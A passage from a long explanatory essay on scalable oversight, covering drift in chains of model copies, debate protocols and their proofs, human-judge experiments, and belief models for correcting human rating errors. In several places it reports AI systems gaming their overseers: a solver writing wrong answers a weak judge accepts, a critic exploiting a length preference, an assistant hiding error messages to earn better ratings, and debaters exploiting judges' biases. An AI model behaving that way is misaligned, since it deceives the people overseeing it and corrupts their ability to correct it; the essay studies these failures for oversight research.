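If s is 0, all the chains end at the same value wherever they start, and if s is 1, the differences between the initial texts remain in full. The researchers call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. Its position is I/(1 − s), the value that the line maps to itself. They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and measure, although some were weak.

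Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. This is encouraging for HCH if H asks narrow questions, but worrying if H asks other copies for their general thoughts. Among text properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell almost to zero. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

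The result after a single step often didn't predict the result of a whole chain. With the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Testing one copy of H on one message at a time could be misleading in the same way.

Text passed along a chain of copies can also change suddenly. In a preliminary experiment in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), 50 copies of a model passed on a story, which stayed much the same for a while and then changed in a burst. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few steps.

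Conversations between two copies of the same model are closer to an exchange between copies of H. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk about anything. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to subjects such as consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares Claude to a slightly hippie-like person who may mention spiritual bliss now and then. When two such people respond to each other, this small bias builds up.

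Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 with 200 30-turn conversations for each of several Claude models and found that the subjects had changed. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about its uncertainty over its own experience, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself.

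The endings differed too. About a third of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in spiritual affirmations and symbols, but this disappeared in Claude 4.5 and later models. 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji, while 55% of Mythos Preview's stayed coherent but kept returning to being unable to end the conversation. Changes in training therefore removed one attractor, but the new models had others.

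These models weren't given a task, whereas H's copies would have a question to answer. Some conversations began with a small task the models had made up, but they abandoned it within a few turns. Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that a set topic doesn't prevent drift either. They had models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, and turned each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations of different models started out similar and then diverged, and each model had its own typical kind of ending. This also happened when the researchers didn't assign the models a side.

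The debates didn't reliably make the models' opinions more extreme. Much of the drift was in style, such as how often a model flattered its partner or commented on the conversation. Flattery could still affect an answer if it made H less willing to point out another copy's mistake.

### Does HCH give messages room to drift?

None of these experiments tested HCH, and the researchers don't infer anything about it from their results. One important difference is that people in a telephone game see only the last version of the message, while copies of H could pass along the user's original question.

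The theorem's result changes if every copy reads the original question as well as the latest message, because each copy then starts with the beliefs H would have after reading the question alone. If the question is a typical B message, H alone would choose framing A 37% of the time, and the chain would approach 37% instead of 70%. If typical messages are 99% reliable, the chain would approach about 2%. A chain of any length ends up no more biased than a single copy of H who reads the question.

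But a low-bandwidth overseer may be unable to read the whole question, so limiting how much overseers read would make drift easier, although it makes attacks harder. Even a copy who could read everything might pay more attention to the latest message than to a question from several levels up.

HCH also needs fewer consecutive steps than its size suggests. Even in the tree of eleven billion people described earlier, a question is handed over only ten times on its way to the bottom. That may be too few times for a clear message to change much, but it is plenty for a vague one, since three steps were enough in the example with 80% reliable messages.

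Training adds a second chain, from each model to the next. Perez and colleagues mention studies in which models trained on earlier models' outputs stopped producing the rarer kinds of output. H takes part in every round of iterated amplification, which should help correct this, but only if H notices what is missing.

Copies can check one another, but voting doesn't remove a bias they share. If three copies in the example read each message and the majority chooses the framing, the chain settles on A about 73% of the time, slightly worse than the 70% without a vote. Asking a fresh copy to compare the final answer with the original question would probably help more. It would catch an answer about malaria drugs when the user had asked about vaccines, but it might miss that the other copies had all treated surgery as a question of risk, because it would probably have done the same.

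### Using several different people

Steiner thinks copies of one person are more likely than a group of different people to have large, long-lasting and strange attractors. Ordinary research groups may drift too, as the argument for copying real researchers suggests, but they don't all drift for the same psychological reasons. This is another reason to imitate several people together, perhaps by having them post on a forum. One person suggested that the group could include everyone who works on AI safety, but not the whole world, because a hostile AI might already be influencing some people.

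In the framing example, suppose a second person has the opposite bias, with a prior of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. If each message goes to one of the two at random, the chain settles at 50%. A second person who shared H's bias would not change where the chain settles. The chains of Kalish and colleagues contained different people, and most still ended with the same sort of line. Designers would therefore have to choose people whose biases differ on the questions that matter, which requires knowing something about those biases.

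In a mixed group, one model may also influence the others more than they influence it. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two models' final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. One pair ended up 68% closer, and another slightly further apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 also pulled all of its partners towards its own style, so that they commented more on the conversation itself.

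In the mixed debates, most of the models' final responses moved partly towards the partner's usual ending, but they also moved a long way in other directions, so the result wasn't simply a compromise. If people do the same, testing each member of a group with copies of themselves won't show where the group will end up, and designers will have to test the members together.

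## Can an oversight scheme tolerate human errors that nobody has identified?

Testing overseers, alone or in groups, reveals only mistakes the testers can recognize. Some researchers have therefore tried to design schemes that still reach the right answer when H is sometimes wrong and nobody knows where.

Most of this work is about debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, H decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. As in the game about the photograph of a cat, the debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns something small enough for H to check, so H no longer has to split the question. HCH would explore every branch of the tree, but a debate follows only one. That can be enough, just as a single game of Go is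 evidence about who the better player is, because good players have already considered the other moves and avoided the losing ones.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win. It represents H as an oracle, a box that answers questions without revealing how. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the oracle O answers yes to each question z with some probability P[O(z) = 1].

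Suppose a researcher wants an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear flaw. Whether a study is clearly flawed is a matter of human judgement, and the question may come up thousands of times. Debater A carries out the instructions and estimates, for each study, how likely a person is to call it flawed. Debater B can stop the process at any step. If A estimates a 75% chance for one study and B objects, human raters judge that study. A wins if close to three quarters of them say it is flawed. If B never objects, A's conclusion stands.

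The proof requires that the conclusion not depend too delicately on H's answers. Let M be the instructions and x the question under review. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question z).

If K is 5 and the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a yes at the end changes by less than five points. The number of human judgements needed for the debate then grows with K² but not with the length of the task. That number can still be very large. When K is 1, the published rules require about twenty million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step, because they must detect a discrepancy of one in six hundred. Proofs like this are rarely optimised to give the smallest possible number.

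The condition covers small differences spread over many questions. It gives no protection if H always gets one question wrong, even if H is right about all the others. The largest difference between H and a perfect judge is then 1, so the formula allows the conclusion to change completely. The debate is supposed to reach whatever conclusion H would reach by checking every step, even if H would make mistakes along the way. Brown-Cohen et al. leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

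The debaters also have to predict H's answers very accurately, so the trained systems will have learned a lot about how H thinks, even if the designers know nothing about it.

Later proposals assign the roles differently but keep the assumption about H. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with one AI that has to prove its answer, but keeps the oracle. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a fallible person carries out the checks. The method's guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does a check incorrectly, and anyone using the method has to supply both rates.

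### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, debater A has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. Letting the debaters go straight to the disputed part would take much less work, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. Beth Barnes and her colleagues noticed this in experiments with human debaters and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

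The number that Harry had to factor, 181,429, is 397 × 457, which a computer finds immediately. But nobody knows a fast way to factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, although a quick test can show that it isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which, and he loses if he challenges a true one.

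Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller claims.
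3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of these claims being true or false.
4. A computer picks one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for that claim. The possible rewards grow each time.
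6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his earlier estimate that the number isn't prime, so Alice gains nothing by calling that estimate wrong. Suppose she then picks a range and says 90% is too low. If someone could check the range, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she would gain nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the flaw was, and then the argument would no longer be obfuscated.

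Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs rises steeply with the number of claims at each step. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and thirty have more than a billion. Alice can therefore split each question into only a few parts at a time.

Bob could also use his estimates unfairly. If Alice's argument is true but has many steps, he can make each one sound slightly doubtful until the whole argument looks weak. The rules therefore work only for arguments that don't depend too much on small doubts. Suppose each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors coincide,

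P[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ × ε.

If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to hold, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the conclusion can fail up to 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. If 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those 200 would have to be flawed to eliminate the majority, so ρ is only 4. With three levels of splitting, the proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ⁴, which is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. Training therefore gets a weaker signal when the argument is less stable.

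Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true answer, because the rules can't distinguish her from a liar with an unstable argument and reject both. The original proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake in July 2026.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't protect against a mistaken human judge, because it treats the judge's answer in the last step as the truth. It prevents one AI from hiding a flaw from another, but it doesn't help if the judge can't recognize the flaw when it appears.

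### Letting a debater overrule H

Irving addressed H's own mistakes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which he wrote in 2025 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Some errors are already known, and designers can presumably deal with those in other ways. For the rest, he suggests assuming that there aren't too many. If μ describes how often each question x comes up, then

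P[H is wrong about x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

With ε at 1%, H is wrong about at most one question in a hundred, but nobody knows which ones.

Irving then lets Bob, who is trying to disprove Alice's claim, choose a set of questions and replace H's answers to them with anything he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of μ. If Alice can win anyway, her argument doesn't depend on H being right about any particular small set of questions. The questions H actually gets wrong are one of the sets Bob could have chosen, so H's mistakes can't be what made her win, and neither Bob nor the designers have to find them.

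Suppose Alice argues that clinics understate how often dry eyes last. If her whole case depends on H's opinion of one study, Bob will overrule H about that study. If she has twenty separate studies and Bob can overrule H about only two, she can still win. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim holds no matter which fraction ε of H's answers Bob overrules. Debaters with limited computing power can consider only sets of questions they can describe efficiently, and Irving is less sure what happens in that case.

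The harder problem is choosing μ. It could describe the questions that people normally ask or the ones that trained debaters ask H, and these may be very different. Debaters could learn to concentrate on strange questions that people rarely ask. H might be wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand and still be wrong about most of the questions in a debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect something similar when AI agents do research, because the mistakes that remain after optimization are the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

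If μ describes the debaters' questions, H's error rate could therefore be far above ε, and Bob wouldn't have enough rejections to cover the mistakes. But if μ describes all ordinary questions, Bob may have too many rejections. Questions about eye surgery are surely less than 1% of everything people ask, so Bob could overrule H about all of them, and Alice could never establish anything about eye surgery. A commenter made the same objection using the question of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Bob can reject every answer involving that program, because it is a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Limiting μ to one subject would help, but someone would have to decide where the subject ends and know how reliable H is within it.

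Bob's set of rejected questions also poses a practical problem. It could be far too large to write down, but Bob mustn't change it during the debate to suit himself. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question is known. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and Cliff returns to the saved state after each answer, so he can't change his answers as the debate goes on. Before the debate starts, the designers draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.

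Cliff would have to plan for the whole debate before it begins, which could be very hard. Irving considers letting Cliff decide gradually as the debate moves down the tree. But H may be asked the same question in different branches, so the designers can't simply give each branch its own share of the rejections. Irving hasn't found a way around this problem.

Another commenter asked how to choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers to compare with H's. The other was to raise ε until the system stops being useful for its job, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, but H's actual error rate may be higher.

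### What a safety case needs from human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. The argument is that debate training makes the agent honest nearly all the time, that continued training keeps it honest, and that its few remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm.

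During training, a model that imitates human judges decides most of the debates, much as H′ stands in for H. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, so Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic ones. They need limits on how often people are wrong about the facts and how often the model misrepresents people's judgments. If people are wrong about 3% of the questions and the model misrepresents them on another 2%, up to 5% of the rewards could go to the wrong debater.

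Trial debates about mathematics could help measure human error, because the organizers can check who was right. However, people who judge proofs well may not judge research plans well. For questions without known answers, the researchers suggest looking for known biases, but they admit there may be others. They also don't know how low the error rate has to be. Worse, the model could deliberately misrepresent people to help the agent it is supposed to judge.

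Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be "one of the most challenging parts" of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges carefully, and forbidding claims that people tend to get wrong. They also exclude questions about values, which iterated amplification was meant to handle. These measures make human error less likely but don't remove it. For instance, people who work on AI safety may all be too ready to believe that a new safety method works.

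*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases because they tend to justify a system after it has been developed. In industries with a longer record of managing dangerous systems, a safety case covers the system's whole life. If a scheme depends on human judges, doing the same would probably mean remeasuring the judges' errors whenever the debaters change.

### How well do people judge debates?

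Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, human judges outperformed AI judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that AI judges benefited less from debate when there was no such hidden text.

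*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 507 participants. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. One group chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the claims, sometimes the false one.

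| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a single AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Reading a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many false beliefs without anyone telling the debaters what a judge believed, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to do without a list of H's errors. But individual judges still chose the wrong claim 42% of the time, far above an ε of 1%. Debate judges were more reliable when they were more confident. Judgements with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only about a quarter of the total. Voting would probably help less among copies of one person than among different people.

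These debaters weren't trying to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater does. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with 369 people as judges. In most debates, one side used a tactic that exploits a known bias: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge, adding length, using jargon, or including logical fallacies. The tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The study had too few judges per tactic to show that any single tactic worked.

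Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used such a tactic. Of those who could, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, but people may also find it easier to see manipulation in an argument they have already rejected. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations.

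Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The honest side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so part of the difference may be that some stories were easier. If the effect is real, designers can run each debate in both orders, but only because someone noticed the problem. A debater in training might find a weakness that nobody has noticed.

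### When the judge is a weaker AI

Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges, and the results varied widely. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers also put AI judges in panels and instructed some of them to start with false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of the same model, a judge in a correct minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time, while a judge in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, letting copies of one overseer discuss a question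 until they agree seems risky. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels that began with a correct majority.

Unlike those experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained debaters to win. The researchers trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a weaker model that judged whether its answers were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The solver improved at first, but then it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

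When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for truly correct answers. Accuracy also didn't fall afterwards, which matters more than the two-point gain because nobody could tell when to stop training on questions without known answers. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but another round of debate made up for it.

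The researchers hadn't listed the judge's weaknesses before training, but the critic still protected the judge from many of them. In early attempts, however, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for longer arguments. It wrote more and more until it won almost every debate, including those in which the solution was right. The researchers had to notice this and limit the critic to 150 words, which also made it harder for the critic to explain subtle errors. They think the players will probably exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

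A critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a large advantage is also risky. The paper cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less often as the overseen system became stronger.

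### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind (2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods, including debate, that help people tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, and describes them as its way of training systems to pursue the right goals. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the company's 2025 AI safety paper is still the best account of their team's overall vision, and that the team now concentrates more on getting its work into production. Irving notes that Anthropic's research agenda, like the safety-case sketch, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

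A post that accompanies *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate and similar methods may not be enough to supervise AI agents that do alignment research, because these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. For example, ten studies that all rely on the same faulty measurement are little better than one, but a judge who sees each of them separately may count them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

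### An error rate is still a fact about people

Under Irving's error model, designers need only an upper limit on how often H makes mistakes, and testing that limit can take surprisingly few questions. If H answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, designers can be about 95% confident that H's error rate on questions of that sort is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand, they would need H to answer about 30,000 questions without a mistake.

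To test H, the designers need to know the right answers, and they need to draw the questions from those H will face. Debaters ask different questions as they learn, so a test result from early in training may not apply later. Often nobody knows the answers to the most important questions. If the designers knew them, they could train the AI on those answers and wouldn't need H.

A proof about H's errors must assume what form they take, such as a small chance of error on every question or a few questions that H always gets wrong. The proof cannot establish that this assumption is true, but mathematics can limit the damage once someone has justified it. Designers can apply an error rate from questions with known answers to questions without them only if they have a reason to think that people judge both kinds equally well, and that reason has to come from knowledge of how people judge.

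## What can be learned by studying overseers, and at what risk?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who was then his colleague at OpenAI, called for experiments on how people judge. They argued that if people always answered questions about their values correctly, only machine-learning problems would remain. But people have biases and limited knowledge, and the harm this does depends on who answers, what the question is and how it is asked. Theory can't settle how large these effects are, so researchers have to measure them.

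Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias when somebody points it out would do better with debate than alone, but one who likes to hear the bias confirmed would do worse. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this an intuition and didn't know whether people are above that threshold.

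### Experiments with people in every role

They listed seven questions to study: how good ordinary people are as judges, whether anyone can pick out the better ones, whether skill in one subject carries over to others, whether training helps, which questions people answer best, which rules make debates easier to judge, and how several judges should work together.

AI systems couldn't debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. In one design, two experts, one of whom lies, argue in front of a judge who knows little about the subject. They tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, the layperson judging believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged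 it identified the honest expert. Two debates prove very little, but a misunderstanding like this has nothing to do with how clever or honest the judge is, and a simple change to the rules can fix it.

Most of these experiments need questions with known answers. Irving and Askell suggested a way to partly avoid this. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some with names that sounded white and some with names that sounded African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply, which shows that something is wrong even if you don't know who deserves the job. Designers could test H similarly by changing only the patient's name in the eye-surgery question and counting how often the advice changes. An overseer who gives everyone the same bad advice would still pass this test.

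The designers of an oversight scheme can choose their judges, train them, and exclude questions that people answer badly, whereas psychologists usually want to know how people behave in everyday life. Forecasting research is an encouraging precedent. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, kept doing so for years, and improved further in teams. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train similar "superjudges".

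When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists. AI systems have since learned to debate fluently, so researchers can now test human judges with real AI debaters, as in the experiments on obscure scientific subjects and detective stories described earlier. Those experiments didn't settle whether a good judge of detective stories is also a good judge of alignment research.

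### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

Designers could also accept that H will make mistakes and correct for them afterwards. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. In this method, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce what they prefer.

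In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software, and the person rating it sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the second installation fails silently, the person may assume that the assistant never attempted it, which seems less bad than a failed attempt. The assistant gets better ratings for hiding errors, so it learns to hide them.

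Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the person takes silence to mean that nothing happened. The assistant then learns to fill the log with details that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and this one overjustification. They prove that, if the same events always look the same to the person, a strategy that is best according to the ratings but not in reality must have at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best strategy that the ratings would reject.

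To correct for this, let G(s) be how good the events s really are for the person, and let B(s | o) be how likely the person thinks s is after seeing o. The person's ratings of o then depend on

Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where the sum covers everything that might have happened. Ordinary training treats this as the value of what actually happened. Designers who know B can instead look for a G that explains all the ratings.

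Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four situations. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that used the person's beliefs found the best strategy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that case fitted several values of G. They also proved that when the ratings determine G, a small error in the designers' account of B causes only a small error in G. But a real person doesn't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer.

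### What a belief model contains

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of advice warns of the risks. Their human belief model has four parts, written (Ω, Λ, E, V):

- Ω is the set of features the person cares about.
- Λ describes how strongly each feature is really present in each thing the AI might do.
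- E describes how strongly the person believes each feature is present, given what they see.
- V is the set of weights the person might give the features.

The real value of an answer is the weighted sum of its real features. The person's rating applies the same weights to the features they believe the answer has.

Suppose H rates two answers to the question about eye surgery. H gives 10 points for warning of the risks and 2 for being easy to read, but the designers don't know these weights. The shorter answer leaves out the risk of dry eyes, and H doesn't notice.

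| | Really warns | Really easy to read | H thinks it warns | H thinks it is easy to read | H's rating | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Long answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A system that trains on the ratings learns to give the short answer. But designers who know what H believes can write w for the weight on warnings and e for the weight on easy reading. The ratings then give them two equations:

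w + e = 12 and w = 10.

So e is 2. When they apply these weights to what the answers actually contain, the short one is worth 2 and the long one 10. They have recovered H's values from a misleading rating without knowing why H missed the omission.

They had to know that the short answer leaves something out, so they could simply have told H, which would be easier for two answers. A belief model would be more useful if an AI could spot omissions in millions of answers, or errors that H couldn't follow even with an explanation.

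Sometimes the designers can't work out the weights from the ratings, even when they know exactly what H believes. Suppose H also thinks that the long answer is easy to read. Both answers then get 12 points, and the designers know only that w + e = 12. The weights could be 10 and 2, which would make the long answer better, or 2 and 10, which would make the short one better. Asking H to rate the same answers again won't show which weights are right.

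Lang and Forré call what remains the ambiguity, and prove that it equals

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Here ker E is the set of weight changes that leave every rating the same. The formula gives the effect on the real values of those changes that V also allows. If they have no effect, the belief model is complete and the ratings determine the values.

In one example, a person rates computer code and overlooks a security flaw. If the person never notices a flaw in any of the code, the ratings contain no information about how much they mind flaws, and a system might even conclude that the person likes flaws. Adding one piece of code with an obvious flaw solves the problem, even though the person still overlooks the security flaw. So H doesn't have to catch every fault, but a belief model can recover H's opinion of a kind of fault only if H recognizes that kind at least some of the time.

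### A model that covers the true one

Nobody has a complete list of the features that H uses, so Lang and Forré ask for less than the true belief model. Model A covers model B if, for any weights B allows, A allows weights that give the same real values and ratings. They prove that if the designers' model is complete and covers the true one, it leads to the right values even when its features differ from H's.

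For example, the designers might replace "warns of the risks" with "mentions dry eyes" and "mentions glare at night". If H's idea of a warning is the average of these two, both in H's beliefs and in reality, then giving 5 points for each produces the same score as giving 10 points for a warning, and the designers don't need to learn that H thinks of them as one thing. But a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Here the designers have three unknown weights instead of two, so they may need ratings of three suitably different answers.

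Knowing something about the person's values can make up for this. Lang and Forré describe a small world in which a robot hand should press a button, but the person sees the scene from the edge and can't tell positions apart in one direction. The person's ratings alone don't determine their values, but they do if the designers can assume that the person doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored.

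One proposal for real tasks is to take the features from inside a large AI model. Tools called sparse autoencoders use a fairly simple calculation to turn a model's internal activity into features people can understand. This suggests that a capable model's internal features might be rich enough to cover H's. The designers would need one version of the model to identify what is actually in an answer, and another to represent the answer as H would see it. They would use the second version to work out the weights from H's ratings, and the first to score new answers.

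Lang and Forré consider getting a model to see an answer the way H would the most speculative part. They suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might overlook the same things a human would. But instructions might change only what the model writes, while its internal activity still represents the mistake. An earlier version might also have blind spots that no person shares.

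Belief models correct for what H fails to see, assuming that H's values stay the same. They could help if H overlooks dry eyes, but not if a message has turned H against the patient. The designers also can't work out H's beliefs from H's answers alone, for much the same reason that behaviour doesn't reveal preferences.

### Is predicting people enough?

A model that sees things as H does would have to predict people very well. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a general model of this kind, called Centaur. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments ranged from risk-taking to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

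Centaur predicted the behavior of people whose data it hadn't trained on better than existing psychological models did. It also handled new cover stories, changes to the tasks and new subject areas. In economic games, it predicted other players' moves correctly 64% of the time when they were people but only 35% of the time when the player was artificial with matching statistics, and people had shown the same kind of difference. After the extra training, its internal activity also corresponded more closely to activity in human brains.

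Critics accept much of this but deny that it explains anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur beat existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments, but disputes that this amounts to a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, so improving it would produce a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks like a person from one that only gives the same answers.

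None of this needs to worry someone who only wants a model, H′, to stand in for H. Musslick (2025) points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't model how proteins fold. A simulated participant could likewise be useful just because it behaves realistically. H′ only has to give the same answers as H.

The more worrying criticism is that Centaur sometimes doesn't behave like a person. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's. Sceptics cited in O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, say it remembers far too many digits and reacts faster than any human could.

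So a model can predict people in a huge range of experiments and still fail a simple test outside that range. Someone who knows that people can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory can predict that they'll fail to repeat fifty digits, even if nobody has ever asked them to. Designers face a similar problem with attacks, which will probably differ from anything in H's record. They don't need an explanation of H's answers to ordinary questions, but for unusual ones an explanation could help more than another million examples.

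Prediction can also help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues studied how people chose between two products rated by experts of differing reliability. Another language model had proposed a simple rule that switched between two strategies. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In many of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers changed the rule to blend the two strategies, it predicted choices as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand. Researchers could likewise use H′ to find answers that their best theory of H gets wrong.

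### Looking inside an imitation of H

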